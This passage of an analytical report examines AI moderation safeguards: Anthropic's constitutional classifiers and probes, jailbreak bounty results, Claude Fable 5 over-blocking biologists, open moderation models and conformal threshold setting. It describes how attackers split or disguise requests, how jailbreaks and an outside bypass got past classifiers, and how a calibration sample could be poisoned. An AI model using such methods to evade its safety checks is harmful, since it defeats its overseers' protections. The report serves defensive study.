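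Violating the ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. With some exceptions, the AI Office is solely responsible when companies in the same group make both the general-purpose model and the system built on it, so the office would probably handle Grok. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

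Critics doubt that a new ban was the best remedy. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the bans rushed and objects that companies in the EU can still export systems that are illegal at home. Vergnolle asks whether the EU should have enforced the Digital Services Act vigorously instead. But that law's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues find most of the harm on small, often offshore sites. They searched 200 such sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of only eight were online at the time. The sites had set up pages for 22 members that showed a biography or portrait next to links to AI tools for making the images.

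Small sites are also the hardest to reach with the new ban. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban took effect. The Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, which lead users to these sites, what they were doing to stop the spread of such apps.

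## Anthropic's classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic uses written rules to produce training examples for classifiers, whereas OpenAI's image monitors apply a written policy directly to each picture. Anthropic's classifiers block requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hashes and keywords don't work well for this because the answers are new text each time and much of their vocabulary also appears in chemistry lessons.

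### From rules to a working filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call the list of rules a constitution. Their published example concerns chemical weapons. The prohibited part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted part includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household products. The researchers turned such a list into a filter in five steps:

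1. A model trained to comply with every request wrote questions for each category, permitted and prohibited, and then wrote harmless and harmful answers to them.
2. Another model removed accidental refusals, which would have taught the classifiers the wrong lesson.
3. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
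4. The researchers added ordinary harmless questions and answers. These came from contractors, not from the conversations of Claude's users.
5. They trained two language models on the collection, one to classify prompts and the other to classify answers.

The answer classifier produces a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. The service stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. Among 10,000 answers to attacks, the researchers found 117 that would have given the user harmful information before being stopped. In an earlier test, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

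The classifiers worked best when the researchers started from models that had not been trained to refuse requests. A model trained to avoid harm has already learned a standard of harm that can differ from the written rules. For example, it might classify every discussion of explosives as prohibited when the rules prohibit only some.

To update the library, Anthropic rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. Adding a category takes less work than with an ordinary classifier because developers don't have to collect and label thousands of real conversations. Updating is still slower than editing a keyword list. If developers delete a rule to stop unwanted blocks, they have to retrain the classifiers and then test whether the blocks have stopped.

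### Why the permitted examples matter

A classifier that has seen only prohibited chemistry and everyday conversation may learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious. Examples of permitted chemistry teach it to tell the two kinds of chemistry apart. They also improve recall, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives on several sets of ordinary prompts below fixed limits. If harmless chemistry questions get high scores, the thresholds have to rise to keep false positives within those limits, and more attacks get through. Robustness improved by over 40% when they included the examples generated from the rules for permitted content.

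The permitted categories include phishing, counterfeit money, fake identity documents and non-consensual deepfakes. The researchers labelled these as harmless for this classifier so that it would learn to recognise chemical weapons rather than bad intentions in general. The model's own refusals have to cover other harmful requests. A low error rate for these classifiers is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for illegal content in general. The method would suit some legal categories badly. Although a model can write any number of example requests for weapons, no set of written examples can establish whether the person in a photograph consented. Generating training examples of child abuse images would itself be a crime in the UK.

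The researchers also reduced false positives by looking at what an earlier version had wrongly blocked, adding those topics to the permitted rules and retraining. This is a reasonable way to correct a library, though it depends on someone noticing the mistakes.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its first prototype, meaning a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None submitted a jailbreak that got the guarded model to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so the result applies to a filter that blocked too much for any company to use. By May 2025, an Anthropic bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which the company patched, according to TIME's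 *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

An improved version with the chemical-weapons rules was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Sampling error alone means the true increase could be between roughly 0.2 and 0.6 points. The same method with a different set of rules, covering all four kinds of weapon, had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic, so the scope of the rules evidently matters a great deal.

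An average over all users also hides who gets blocked. The improved chemical-weapons version did considerably worse on chemistry.

| Material | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% more than without the classifiers |
| Real users' chemistry questions | 3.4%, in addition to the 3.6% the model refused by itself |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test | 1.5% |
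| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test written for experts | 26% |

If errors were independent, someone who asked ten GPQA-style questions would have a 95% chance of at least one wrongful block, compared with 14% for ten MMLU-style questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry. That seems plausible, but it also means that the filters that are cheapest to run will tend to wrongly block experts most often.

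### Judging the prompt and the answer together

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its prompt. They did this because attackers could split or disguise harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked prohibited on its own.

The joint classifier checks the prompt before the model replies, then checks the answer together with the prompt as each batch of tokens is generated. The researchers did not need a special training method, because they could run an ordinary prompt classifier on the whole exchange. This increased the computation used by the safeguards by half, since a larger model now had to process the answers as well.

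Jailbreaks that evade the filter may still make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult science test using two types of successful jailbreak. Accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The gap suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less, so defenders can't rely on this effect.

### The probe and the second stage

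To reduce the cost, the researchers added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the guarded model has already computed. As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of internal numbers called activations at each of its layers. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a_t is the list of activations at token t, w the list of weights and b a constant, then the score at that token is

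z_t = w · a_t + b.

A high score means that the exchange looks harmful. During training, the researchers averaged the score over a window of 16 tokens and converted the average to a probability:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−m_t)).

Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping a harmless answer. Suppose fifteen tokens in a window score −4 and one scores 6. The token scoring 6 would by itself give a 99.8% probability of harm, but the window's average of −3.375 gives about 3%. Harmful text should produce high scores for many tokens in a row, so the average still rises. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

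The training labels create another difficulty. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge it while the answer is still incomplete. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one may go on to something prohibited. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared paragraph. The researchers therefore gave each position in an exchange a different weight in training:

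weight at t = e^(m_t) / (sum of e^(m_s) over all positions s).

Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalised for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which matters because a single flag stops the rest of an answer. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

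The probe takes very little computation to run. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the researchers calculate that a probe on all layers would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier based on the smallest comparable model in their example, which has 4 billion parameters, would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe.

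In the final design, the probe screens everything and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The decision then depends on both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a 3 and the classifier gives it a −4. The final score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15, so with a threshold of 0 the answer would continue. Adding the classifier is particularly useful for scientists, because the researchers found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

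### What the comparison shows

Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack four systems with questions about weapons. They counted a high-risk failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The table combines their counts with the other results.

| System | Model it guarded | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Production traffic flagged | Computing cost of the safeguard (separate checks = 100) |
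|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Joint check | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Joint check in two stages, no probe | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with the probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The failure rate fell by almost three quarters between the first row and the last, but the last row contains only one failure. If the two systems were equally weak, a difference at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence for reading the prompt and answer together is somewhat stronger. The three systems that did so had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time if all the systems were equally weak. Both calculations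 treat queries as independent, but a tester may send hundreds of variations on one idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

A rate per query also depends on how the testers work. If they send more careless queries, the rate falls even though the system is no safer. The time needed to find a failure gives a slightly different picture:

- With separate checks, testers found four jailbreaks that answered all eight questions at half detail or better, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates.
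- With the joint check, they found one, which took 100 hours.
- With the final system, they found none in an estimated 1,736 hours, though the single high-risk failure took only 30 hours to discover.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that lacked the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort. A well-funded attacker could presumably hire similar experts.

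Besides the design of their checks, the systems differed in the models they guarded, three in all, and the later classifiers came from newer language models. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments to testers before the two-stage test. They argue that the guarded model made little difference, because earlier tests showed that robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. That is a fair argument, but the comparison still does not separate the effect of a better design from that of a better classifier.

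The fall in the flag rate is the least certain of the improvements. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% measures additional refusals in a small sample, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% comes from a shadow run in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the result. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design with separate checks, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic. The final system's rate is only about a third lower than that, and it is higher than the rates of the two intermediate systems. Most of the drop from 0.38% must therefore have causes other than the new design, such as different thresholds or newer training data.

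Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, although it is the share of all queries flagged. The difference is negligible for the average user, but a toxicologist's false positive rate could be many times higher than 0.05%.

The 3.5 in the last row is a percentage of the old safeguard's cost, not of the cost of running Claude. The first published system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. Anthropic puts the added cost at roughly 1%. Even with the uncertainty about the other figures, the saving matters because it removes most of the financial reason for leaving traffic unchecked.

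### How Fable 5 blocked biologists

At first, Anthropic described these classifiers as narrow in scope, telling TIME in 2025 that it was trying to "really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes "a narrow category of harmful content" and states that false positives can occur.

The classifiers' scope became much wider in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model for general use. According to its system card, Anthropic added safeguards against tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier fired, the service passed the request to a weaker model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. Anthropic told Axios that it was "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that some legitimate scientific work would go to the weaker model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model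 for general use*, 2026).

Complaints followed within days. *It blocked us at 'hello'*, a news report from that month, quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, who wrote that the word "cancer" was enough to trigger the biosecurity filter. Other users reported trouble with harmless messages, laboratory management software and editing a security specialist's résumé. These individual complaints can't establish an error rate. The claim about "cancer" also doesn't show that the filter used a word list, since a classifier with very broad rules could react to the same word.

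Anthropic later confirmed the general problem in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), writing that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It argued that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. It also argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. The argument is reasonable if the danger is as great as the company believes. Biologists still got some help from the weaker model, but the disadvantages of the early release fell almost entirely on them.

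The correction followed the method of the original paper. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. The classifier should now rarely block requests for help with interpreting a laboratory result or studying school biology.

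Anthropic says it both improved the classifier's recognition of harmless requests and decided to allow more borderline ones. Either change can produce an 85% reduction, so the figure does not show how much more accurate the classifier became. Separating the two effects would require the recall before and after the update, but the announcement says only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content. Anthropic also kept a safety margin, which means blocking requests that are very probably harmless.

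What counts as a false positive also depends on the rules. Anthropic counts a block as false only if the request falls outside the prohibited scope, and that scope still includes dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. So when a vaccine researcher's legitimate question is sent to a weaker model, Anthropic counts it as a correct match, even though the effect on the researcher is the same as that of an error.

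Outside reports can also lead to tighter restrictions. Researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, which led the US government to restrict access to the model. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. That figure measures recall for one known attack, and the article gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks security specialists doing ordinary work.

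Users can report a wrongful block only if they know it happened. According to *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Anthropic at launch hid its interventions against one kind of request, the development of rival frontier models. Anthropic's revised system card states that these safeguards are no longer different in kind from the others, which presumably means that users now see them. Concealment makes a filter harder to probe, but a user who got a poor answer would not have known whether the model was weak or a classifier had made a mistake.

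### Access for vetted scientists

Some requests are legitimate from one person and dangerous from another, and no wording of the rules can fully solve that. Anthropic has dealt with this by giving some users access to models whose output these classifiers did not restrict, as it described in a 2025 document. Staff vetted each user manually, checking whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with company policy, and how well it protected its information.

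The scheme later grew into the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted places to scientists, but those working in biology and chemistry could still use only its less capable Opus models for their research. The company was working with the US government to set up access to its stronger Mythos models and had just enrolled the first participants.

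Since then, vetted life scientists have been able to apply for the latest of these, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the version for general use, but different safeguards. Anthropic had released version 5.1 in the same two forms in September. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Fable 5.2 gives a rough idea of how much the remaining blocks reduce performance. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The test covers more than biology, so a virologist would probably notice a much larger difference.

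OpenAI has a similar programme and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. It accepts selected institutions that have a service agreement with it, and considers their biosafety, security and intended use. A large pharmaceutical company can meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory or an independent scientist, who may have an equally good reason to apply.

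Vetting can also approve people it should reject, because scientific credentials don't prove good intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*. Anthropic therefore continues to monitor Mythos users automatically after approving them, and by default it keeps their data for 30 days for this purpose.

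## Open moderation models and the setting of thresholds

A company that can't build classifiers like Anthropic's can download a moderation model, a language model already trained to judge whether text is harmful. The company runs the model on its own computers, first on the user's prompt and then on the prompt and answer together. The company's own software determines whether to block, log or escalate.

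Meta's Llama Guard established this approach in 2023. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a newer model of this kind, describes Llama Guard as an instruction-following language model that moderates by classifying prompts and answers against a list of risks. Meta later released Llama Guard 3 and 4, and developers still compare newer models with both.

### Qwen3Guard's middle category

Providers disagree about borderline content, and a model with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" leaves the decision to its developer. Alibaba's Qwen Team therefore gave Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, a third label, "controversial". An operator can block controversial content (strict mode) or let it through (loose mode).

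Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the "controversial" label was assigned. The researchers split their training examples into two halves. They trained a strict model and a permissive one on each half by changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, then used both models to label the other half. They labelled an example controversial if the two models disagreed on it, so the label does not necessarily mean that a person judged the context to matter.

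The choice of mode has a large effect on the results, which developers usually report as an F1 score out of 100:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The largest Qwen3Guard model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the public Aegis test. On OpenAI's moderation test it did better in loose mode, scoring 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. The team reports an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt tests, but that figure uses the better mode for each test. Using either mode for all seven gives an average of about 86, which is a fairer guide for an operator who has to choose a mode in advance.

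On the Qwen3Guard team's own test of politically sensitive Chinese prompts, Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9, while the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 in strict mode and 72.3 in loose mode. A check that flagged every prompt would have scored 76, because 862 of the 1,412 prompts were harmful. The category's written definition covers deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events and public figures, but outsiders can't check whether the team also counted criticism as harmful, because the test is in-house.

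A streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each token as the main model writes it, and flags an answer when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. To train it, the team had to find where each harmful answer first became harmful. They had other models continue the answer from each point, and counted the point as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. Without the second condition, a harmless opening could be labelled unsafe just because models tend to continue it with unsafe or controversial text.

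In 813 hand-labelled answers, the streaming version's first flag fell in the right sentence nearly 86% of the time. Its F1 scores are about two points lower on average than the ordinary version's, but it saves a lot of computation. The ordinary version would process nearly 17,000 tokens in total if it rechecked a 1,024-token answer after every 32 tokens without reusing earlier computation.

### What an update requires

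OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, receives the operator's written policy with each piece of content and reasons about it before giving a verdict, so any edit to the policy applies from the next request. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends this approach for harms that change quickly and for operators with too few examples to train a classifier. Qwen3Guard also receives its policy as text, but it was trained on that one policy with 1.19 million examples, so editing the text may not change its verdicts much.

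The flexibility makes moderation slower and somewhat less accurate. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. In some recent launches, it used up to 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning with an internal model of the same type.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models applied several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the items. Its accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than that. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, it would be about 93%.

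A model that reads its rules at run time may also follow instructions hidden in the user's text. In one test, OpenAI used messages designed to make the models break an operator's instruction. The larger model kept to the instruction 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%. The models were acting as chatbots in this test, so the rates may differ when they classify text. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy, so it may mislead an operator who reads it to find out which rule caused a block.

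HaloGuard 1.0, which Astroware AI and researchers at India's Karunya Institute released in July 2026, uses Anthropic's method of generating training examples from written rules. The rules are divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a permitted counterpart with similar vocabulary, such as fire investigation for arson, so that the model can't rely on suspicious words. As with Anthropic's classifiers, adding a rule requires retraining, which took 8 hours for the smaller model and 31 hours for the larger one on two high-end graphics chips.

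| Model | To add a rule | To stop a wrong block |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Label new examples and retrain | Switch to loose mode if the label is "controversial"; otherwise retrain |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | Write the rule, generate examples and retrain | Raise the threshold for that category, or add permitted examples and retrain |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Write the rule | Reword the rule |

HaloGuard checks only prompts, so a provider needs another model to check the answers. It was trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so its developers propose splitting longer texts into overlapping windows and flagging the whole text if any window looks unsafe. This prevents users from hiding a request behind pages of filler, but it makes false alarms more likely for long documents. At a false positive rate of 4.3% per window, and assuming independent errors, a harmless document that needs four windows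 would have a 16% chance of being flagged.

### Retrieving past decisions

A third way to update a moderation system is to show the model relevant past decisions with each request, without changing the model itself. Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this in *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, using data from a live moderation system at Qihoo 360, the company behind the chatbot Zhinao. The system processes about 12 billion tokens a day and sorts text into a hierarchy of categories whose top two levels follow the TC260 standard.

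The library contains more than 105,000 short notes drawn from about 300,000 labelled examples. Each note describes when it might apply, a mistake that models have made and the correct decision. For every new text, the system searches the notes by meaning and by wording, then adds the ten best matches to the model's instructions. An operator can add or delete a note without retraining the model, and can look up which notes the model was given when it made a wrong decision.

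The test set had 1,500 examples, 934 prohibited and 566 permitted. A language model proposed the labels, three people cross-checked them and an inspector verified the result. With retrieval, the share of examples the tested model put in exactly the right category rose from 46.7% to 82.1%. The false positive rate rose from 6.4% to 7.1%, or from about 36 permitted examples to about 40. Four extra errors are too few to show that retrieval causes more false positives, but it didn't reduce them in this test.

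"Permitted" is a single category, while prohibited content is divided into several. Without any notes, the model recognised about 530 of the 566 permitted examples but put only about 170 of the 934 prohibited ones in exactly the right category. Retrieval raised the second figure to about 706. Most of this gain came from better sorting of examples the model had already recognised as prohibited, since recall rose only from 95.7% to 98.8%. A filter that blocks every prohibited category would benefit from the higher recall but not from the better sorting.

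Some notes also caused new errors because they nearly matched a harmless text. When someone wrote about putting their head down on a desk and crying unnoticed, the system retrieved notes about mental-health risks, and the model classified ordinary sadness as a danger. In another case, the model labelled a question about whether a poor family background affects dating as discrimination.

Sun and Zhang also tried giving the model one fixed summary of the 100 most frequently retrieved notes. With the summary, the model got the exact category right only 69.4% of the time, but its false positive rate was 5.2% and it took about half as long as with retrieval. The summary looks like the better choice for an operator worried mainly about wrongful blocks. All three false positive rates exceed the 5% that China's standard allows for over-refusal, although that limit doesn't apply to filters and the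 test set was not a sample of ordinary traffic.

The rates also depend on what the company prohibits. Its policy treats the question "Are drugs necessarily a negative thing?" as a risk, so blocking it counts as a success.

### Comparisons across languages and on harmless prompts

Developers of competing models produced most of the recent comparisons, so their rankings deserve some caution. *Exstill* (2026) covers 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The middle-sized Qwen3Guard came first, and the developers' own model scored within one F1 point of it. Llama Guard 4 and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored lower than both on prompts and on answers.

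The low rank of gpt-oss-safeguard may be partly due to the policy testers gave it. *TWGuard* (2026), a Taiwan-focused study, used Llama Guard's instructions as the policy, while *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) used the standards its developers had written for labelling their own training data. An operator who writes a better policy could get better results from the same model.

The largest comparison, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), covers 35 models in Russian and English. The developers' own model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored close to the best model, which is more than ten times its size. However, four other models beat it on the public tests alone. The developers had written one of the Russian tests themselves and used it during development.

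A moderation model's poor score on a multilingual test may have little to do with language. The Qwen Team found that Llama Guard 3 averaged 46.6 on a test of toxic text in dozens of languages, but it scored only 50.0 in English. The test counts plain insults as harmful, which not all moderation models do. HaloGuard's developers left the test out because an insult does not ask the model to do anything dangerous.

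HaloGuard's results show a real language problem. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that its two models flagged.

| Language group | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |

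The overall averages in *HaloGuard 1.0* match these figures exactly if "Indic" means only Hindi and "Southeast Asian" means only Thai. Those are the only languages from the two groups in the public test that the developers used, so the problem may be milder or more severe in Tamil or Vietnamese. The developers attribute it to a shortage of training data in these languages, partly because the models that translated the examples refused to translate some of the harmful ones.

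A model built for the region may do better. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 88 on prompts across 11 languages, though on different test data. The paper treats similar scores on prompts and answers as evidence that the model is not overcautious, but a model could be equally overcautious on both.

The English row is also surprising, because the smaller HaloGuard model flagged only 4.3% of harmless prompts across seven other English tests. Some of the difference between tests comes from their labels. HaloGuard's developers re-examined 1,420 cases in which their model had disagreed with a test, and decided that the test was wrong in 51.5% of them. One test had labelled the prompt "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. Many of these corrections are probably right, but the developers applied their own rules and looked only at disagreements, so any mistake that the model and the test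 shared still counted as a success.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested moderation models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one or two such words and 2.65% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% with one word to 3.54% with three, and the rate for IBM's Granite model rose from 1.77% to 10.62%. Each group had only about 113 prompts, so Qwen3Guard's 3.54% is four errors.

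ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, flagged none of the roughly 340 prompts, though with a set of that size its true error rate could still be as high as 0.9%. It may also flag too little, since it scored only about 54 on one of the tests of harmful prompts on which Qwen3Guard scored over 85. Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that the best detector of prompt injection changed with the type of traffic.

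### A threshold with a limit on false positives

An operator therefore can't assume that a published false positive rate will hold for its own users. It can set a threshold from its own traffic instead, using a method called conformal calibration, which puts a mathematical limit on the expected rate:

1. Collect n exchanges that people have confirmed as permitted and that nobody used to train the model.
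2. Score them with the finished model and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false positive rate, a, and use the score at position k as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Flag only exchanges that score above the threshold.

Suppose n is 999 and a is 1%. Then k is 990, and nine of the sample scores lie above the threshold. If future permitted traffic resembles the sample, a new permitted exchange is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined ranking. Only ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a flag is 1%. In general,

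chance of a false flag ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ a.

Tied scores can only lower the chance, because the check doesn't flag an exchange that equals the threshold.

A strict limit needs a large sample. Position k must exist, so (n + 1)(1 − a) can be no greater than n, which means that n must be at least 1/a − 1. For a rate of 0.05%, roughly the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer system flags, the minimum is

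1/0.0005 − 1 = 1,999.

With exactly 1,999 examples, the threshold is the highest score in the sample. With 1,998, no threshold meets the condition, so the check can't flag anything.

The limit applies to the average over many possible samples, so the true rate from any one sample can exceed it. With 1,999 examples and no ties, there is a 37% chance that the true rate exceeds 0.05% and a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.15%. With 199,999 examples, the true rate would nearly always lie between 0.04% and 0.06%.

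A prohibited exchange included in the sample by mistake could do more damage. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is prohibited, a random sample of 1,999 has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Its score may well be the highest and become the threshold, and the check would then miss everything that scores lower. People should therefore review the highest-scoring examples with particular care.

### A test on email

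In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared this conformal method with ordinary threshold setting on 39,935 public emails, not on chatbot prompts. They aimed to separate legitimate mail from spam and phishing with a false positive rate of at most 1%. They used BERT, a small language model, which they trained on such emails, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which estimated a probability without special training. The ordinary method chose a threshold on one set of labelled emails and applied it to another. The conformal method set its threshold using 2,000 legitimate emails.

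| Model | False positives, ordinary | False positives, conformal | Recall, ordinary | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The conformal method kept false positives below 1% for all three models, but it greatly reduced GPT-4o's recall. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so many emails had the same score, and a threshold had to flag either all the emails with a given score or none of them. Two standard recalibration methods made no difference for either model because they can't separate tied scores. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o gave 105 different scores and raised its recall to 73.2%, with false positives at 0.5%.

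The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the conformal method for Claude. A threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate emails in the first set would almost never flag 4% of similar emails by chance. The ordinary method may have treated tied scores one way when choosing the threshold and another way when applying it. If so, an operator who counted the ties correctly could have avoided many of the excess flags without conformal calibration.

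A chatbot operator would usually need a rate well below 1%. When the researchers lowered the limit to 0.1%, BERT's recall was still 96.8%, but Claude's fell to 4%. An operator should therefore reject a model whose scores are too coarse, however good its average results are. A model that returns only a verdict has the same problem unless the operator can get a finer score from it, such as the probability of the generated label, which HaloGuard uses.

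### When traffic changes or users adapt

The guarantee weakens when permitted traffic changes. If the new traffic differs from the sample by ε, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event, the limit rises from a to a + ε. With a at 0.05%, a shift of one percentage point raises the limit to 1.05%, or 21 times the original. The actual rate may rise much less, but the method no longer guarantees that it will. In the email test, Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold on legitimate mail from one collection and tested it on mail from another. The false positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% limit.

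People who disguise prohibited requests reduce recall, which the method does not guarantee. They don't affect the false positive rate, because it depends only on permitted traffic. An attacker could also distort the calibration sample, for instance by sending many harmless messages written to score highly. This would raise the next threshold and let more prohibited requests through.

An overall limit on false flags also does not protect each group of users. If Hindi speakers send 1% of a service's harmless messages, the check could flag 4% of those messages and still keep the overall rate below 0.05%. The operator could set a separate threshold for Hindi, but it would need another 1,999 confirmed examples, and recall in Hindi might fall sharply.

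The operator must also recalibrate after every change to the model, its instructions or its library, because any of these can change the scores. This slows the quick updates somewhat. Rescoring 1,999 examples one after another takes about 19 minutes at the 0.58 seconds per text that Sun and Zhang measured with retrieval. If an edited rule also changes what is permitted, people have to check the labels again before the new threshold is valid.

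## Human review, reports to the authorities and appeals

A check's threshold determines how many exchanges it flags, and people then decide what happens to the users involved. A reviewer can reject the flag, confirm it, suspend the account or pass the case to someone who decides whether to tell the authorities. The verdict can also be used to label the exchange as an example in the feature library, though reviewers who see only flagged content can't supply examples of what the check missed.

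### Two published procedures

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists flag an account or conversation.
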